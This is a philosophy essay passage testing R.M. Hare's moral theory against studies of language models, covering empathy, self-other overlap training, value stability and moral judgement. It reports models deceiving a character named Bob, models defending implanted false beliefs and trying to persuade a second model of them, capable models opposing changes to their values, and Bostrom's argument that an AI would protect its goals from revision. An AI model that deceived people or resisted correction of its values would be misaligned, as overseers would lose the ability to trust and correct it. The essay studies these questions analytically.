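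Bostrom supports his thesis with Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire, but he thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. A very intelligent system might never acquire the beliefs that motivate without a desire, or it might have standing desires strong enough to override them.

Hare's account allows for a machine that plans superbly without grasping what it is like to be anybody, and so wouldn't acquire its victims' preferences by conditional reflection. It also allows for a machine whose standing desires override everything else, which resembles a pure fanatic whose ideal outweighs his victims' preferences. So Hare can accept the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom defines it. He has to deny only that, when the balance of preferences is against it, a machine could fully represent its victims, sincerely judge that they ought to die, and still be right about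 the facts and the logic. Defenders of convergence must also claim that intelligence brings full representation and that the machine would care about making moral judgements at all.

Hare's claim that hardly anyone's ideal is strong enough to prevail was about human beings, and machines also undermine it. A designer might be able to give a machine a preference of any strength. Bostrom points out that software agents can make exact copies of themselves, so if each copy's preferences count, a fanatical agent can add weight to its ideal by copying itself. Harsanyi's measure of a preference's strength, the risk of death someone would accept, also fails because an artificial agent may place no final value on its own survival, and would then accept certain destruction for a gain as small as one more grain of sand counted.

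Hare can't easily reply that a machine that feels nothing has no preferences worth counting, because he counts the victims' unfelt wish to go on living.

### Predicting a preference and sharing it

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text. To continue a prisoner's diary convincingly, it has to infer what the prisoner fears and wants. It doesn't follow that the model shares those wants, even about what should happen to it if it were in the prisoner's place. A system that only predicts could use the same information to comfort the prisoner or to frighten him.

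Researchers can look for the difference inside a model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *The Pain Axis* (2026) reports a more direct test, which measured a pattern of internal activity associated with pain when something harmed the model and when a user was suffering. In all 25 models tested, harm to the model produced more of this activity than the user's suffering did, though separate patterns associated with fear and negative emotion responded strongly to users' states.

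These models apparently register a user's distress, but in a different form from harm to themselves. That is roughly what we would expect from a system that recognises suffering without sharing it. But the test only partly bears on Hare's claim, because the models were talking to the users rather than imagining being them, and it measured patterns of activity rather than preferences. The pattern might also track the pain of whoever is speaking, rather than the model's own. Asking the models may not help, since *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that language models don't report pain states that researchers inject into them.

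A sympathetic manner is even weaker evidence that an artificial reasoner understands a victim's suffering. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to give warmer, more empathetic answers. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they became more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, particularly when users sounded sad. These models had learned mainly to please users, whereas Hare wants the persecutor to understand his victims better.

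### Experiments with victims and changed places

The nearest thing to a test of vivid imagination comes from Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026), in *TPvG*. They adapted an experiment in which people could spend money to reduce the electric shocks another person received, or keep the money and let the shocks go ahead. Eleven language models made the choice repeatedly in a text version where nobody really got hurt. In one condition the text also described how the other person's hand moved after each shock. These descriptions reduced the money kept by £2.46 on average, but the models differed greatly:

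| Model | Money kept without descriptions | Money kept with descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | £10.00 | £1.38 |
| GPT-4o | £10.00 | £3.19 |
| Gemma-2-9B | £9.40 | £3.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | £8.97 | £6.10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | £13.37 | £14.49 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | £0.00 | £0.00 |

Only the first four models showed a statistically significant fall. Hare would predict this, but Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models were reacting to words about harm. By their comparison, people in the original experiment had kept more money as the situation became more real. The models also kept almost nothing when asked once what they would do, but £7.28 on average when they had to decide trial by trial, so their general statements did not predict their choices well. Most importantly, the models were giving up money, which tests something like the creditor's self-interest rather than fanaticism, since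 a fanatic would gladly give up his money.

Other researchers have tested how a change in point of view affects models' moral judgements. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), a model judged a moral dilemma either as an outside observer or while imagining that it was the narrator or the narrator's opponent. Taking a first-person perspective substantially changed its judgements. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports 129,156 judgements by four models on dilemmas the researchers had reworded. Superficial changes reversed 7.5% of the verdicts, while retelling the story from another point of view reversed 24.3%.

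Hare requires moral judgements to be universalizable, so on his account these models were often either contradicting themselves or not making moral judgements. A human judge might well do the same after hearing only one side. The experiments leave out the step Hare cares about, in which someone imagines both positions and then reaches a single judgement that covers them. *Justice After Identity* (2026) proposes comparing a model's choices when it has no assigned position, when it has one, and when it doesn't know which it will have. This would help show whether fair-sounding answers come from impartial reasoning or from the stock phrases of lawyers and journalists.

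### Training a model to represent itself and others alike

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, intervened more directly by trying to make language models represent themselves and others more similarly. Neuroscientists have linked this kind of overlap in the brain to empathy. Carauleanu and colleagues took pairs of sentences that differed only in who wanted to steal something, the model itself or a man called Bob, and adjusted each model so that the two sentences produced more similar internal activity.

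To test the training, the researchers told each model that it wanted to steal a valuable object and that Bob, a burglar, wanted the same object and was asking which room it was in. Sending Bob to the wrong room counted as deception. Three models deceived Bob in 73.6%, 100% and 100% of cases before the training, and in 17.3%, 9.4% and 2.7% afterwards. Asking the models to be honest had made almost no difference. The trained models could still tell Bob's beliefs from their own with at least 95% accuracy, so confusion between the two doesn't explain the drop. In a new story about a treasure hunt, deception fell to zero in the two larger models but stayed above 99% in the smallest.

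This is the best evidence that a change in how a system represents other people can change its conduct. It isn't evidence for conditional reflection, because that is supposed to work without further help, and these researchers used training to push the two representations together. The stories also contained no suffering and no ideal. The models ended up helping a burglar, which suggests that they had come to treat Bob's aim like their own without weighing it against anyone else's. Hare's fanatic has to weigh people's aims against each other, including the aims of people who aren't in the conversation.

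### Whether trained-in values survive argument

A machine would probably get a fanatical ideal from its training, so it matters how firmly training fixes values. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models repeatedly rewrite the standing instructions that guide their behaviour, in 54 runs. The same stated values, chiefly honesty, clarity and curiosity, kept appearing and remained stable, in one case through more than a hundred rewrites. Reflection didn't wear these values away, as Nietzsche might have predicted it would. But the study examined the models' written instructions, not their behaviour. The models also began with respectable values, so we can't tell whether reflection would have preserved a fanatical ideal equally well.

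False beliefs can also persist under criticism. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on invented documents that presented false claims as true. The models kept believing the claims when told to examine their own beliefs critically, and when a second model pointed out contradictions. Sometimes they tried to persuade the second model that the claims were true. Models that had received the claims only as instructions often gave them up. A machine whose ideal rested on such claims would be an impure fanatic, but argument alone might not change its mind.

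The order of training also seems to matter. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compared models that started with different values but ended up with similar ones. The values a model learned first largely determined how well its preferences held up against later prompting. This is uncomfortably like Brandt's case of desires learned so early that cognitive psychotherapy can't remove them. Similarly, *Open Character Training* (2025) found that a character trained into a model withstood hostile prompts better than one set by instructions. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026), moral training made a large model's ethical scores more stable under pressure, cutting their average decline from 0.162 to 0.031, but it lowered the model's accuracy on a standard ethics test from 78.0% to 66.5%.

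Other experiments found models easy to influence. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that models' stated beliefs shift as a conversation gets longer, including when another model argues with them about a moral problem. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes models that became more decisive but also easier to sway after learning from judging their own moral arguments. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers gave models a good character and then rewarded them for bad behaviour. The models kept some of that character but still learned the bad behaviour.

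Whether a model keeps or drops a fanatical ideal is weak evidence about Hare's claim. A model that drops an ideal under persistent argument hasn't necessarily responded to the victims, and it might drop a humane ideal just as quickly. A better experiment would give one model a persecuting ideal and another a humane one, then present both with accurate accounts of what their ideals do to people and with equally forceful arguments that leave the victims out. Hare would predict that the accounts of victims weaken the persecuting ideal far more than anything weakens the humane one.

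### Whether values harden as capability grows

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between two possible states of the world at a time, from a set of 500. More capable models had more coherent preferences. In the largest ones, the chance of a circular preference (A over B, B over C, but C over A) fell below 1%. The models' values also became more alike as capability grew, and the larger models were more opposed to future changes to their values.

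Mazeika and colleagues suggest that capable models increasingly agree because they learned from much the same text, which is a simpler explanation than convergence through reasoning. The models' coherent preferences were also not always impartial. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny this preference if asked outright. A fanatic's preferences can be coherent in the same sense even if he counts some people for much less than others. However, the larger models were generally more averse to gaining power by force.

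Later work casts some doubt on how stable these values are. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's preferences change with the setting in which people use it. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how steady models' moral answers remained while they played different characters. Model size had no systematic effect on steadiness, and model family explained nearly all the variation. Steadiness may therefore depend more on how a company trains its models than on how intelligent they are. These studies compare models of different ability, and none followed a single reasoner to see whether it gave up an ideal as it learned more.

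### Whether a machine makes moral judgements

Dung argues against Häggström with the example of a superintelligence that declares that killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turns everybody into paperclips. Philosophers who think that moral judgement necessarily motivates can accept that such a machine is possible but say that its declaration wasn't a sincere moral judgement. Dung cites Hare's idea that people sometimes use "ought" in inverted commas, to report what others call right. This saves Hare's theory, but the machine is then an amoralist that Hare's argument can't persuade, a result Dung calls "not comforting".

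Applying Hare's test of sincerity to a model means looking at what it does after it has said what it ought to do. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared the values GPT-4o mentioned in its reasoning with those it expressed in its final reply. GPT-4o often mentioned power and achievement without expressing them in its reply, but it was more reliable in expressing universalism, a concern for everyone's welfare, after mentioning it. This is mildly encouraging, although the final replies were only dialogue.

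Self-knowledge does not guarantee good conduct. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) studied models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training on code or trivia. Their average rating of their own harmfulness rose from 0.021 to 0.564, then fell to 0.101 after researchers retrained them. The harmful models could describe what they were like, much as an amoralist can say which of his acts other people would condemn, but they stayed harmful until they were retrained.

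Hare argued against human amoralists that avoiding morality is imprudent, but for a machine it may be prudent. Bostrom argues that almost any agent has a reason to protect its final goals, since it is less likely to achieve them if it stops wanting to. A machine devoted to a fanatical ideal would therefore have a reason not to begin moral thinking that might lead it to give up the ideal. But Bostrom allows for exceptions. An agent that needs others to trust it may do better to make keeping its commitments a final goal, and to let them check that it has done so. Hare's appeal to prudence might work on a machine that needs such trust, but not on one powerful enough to do without it.
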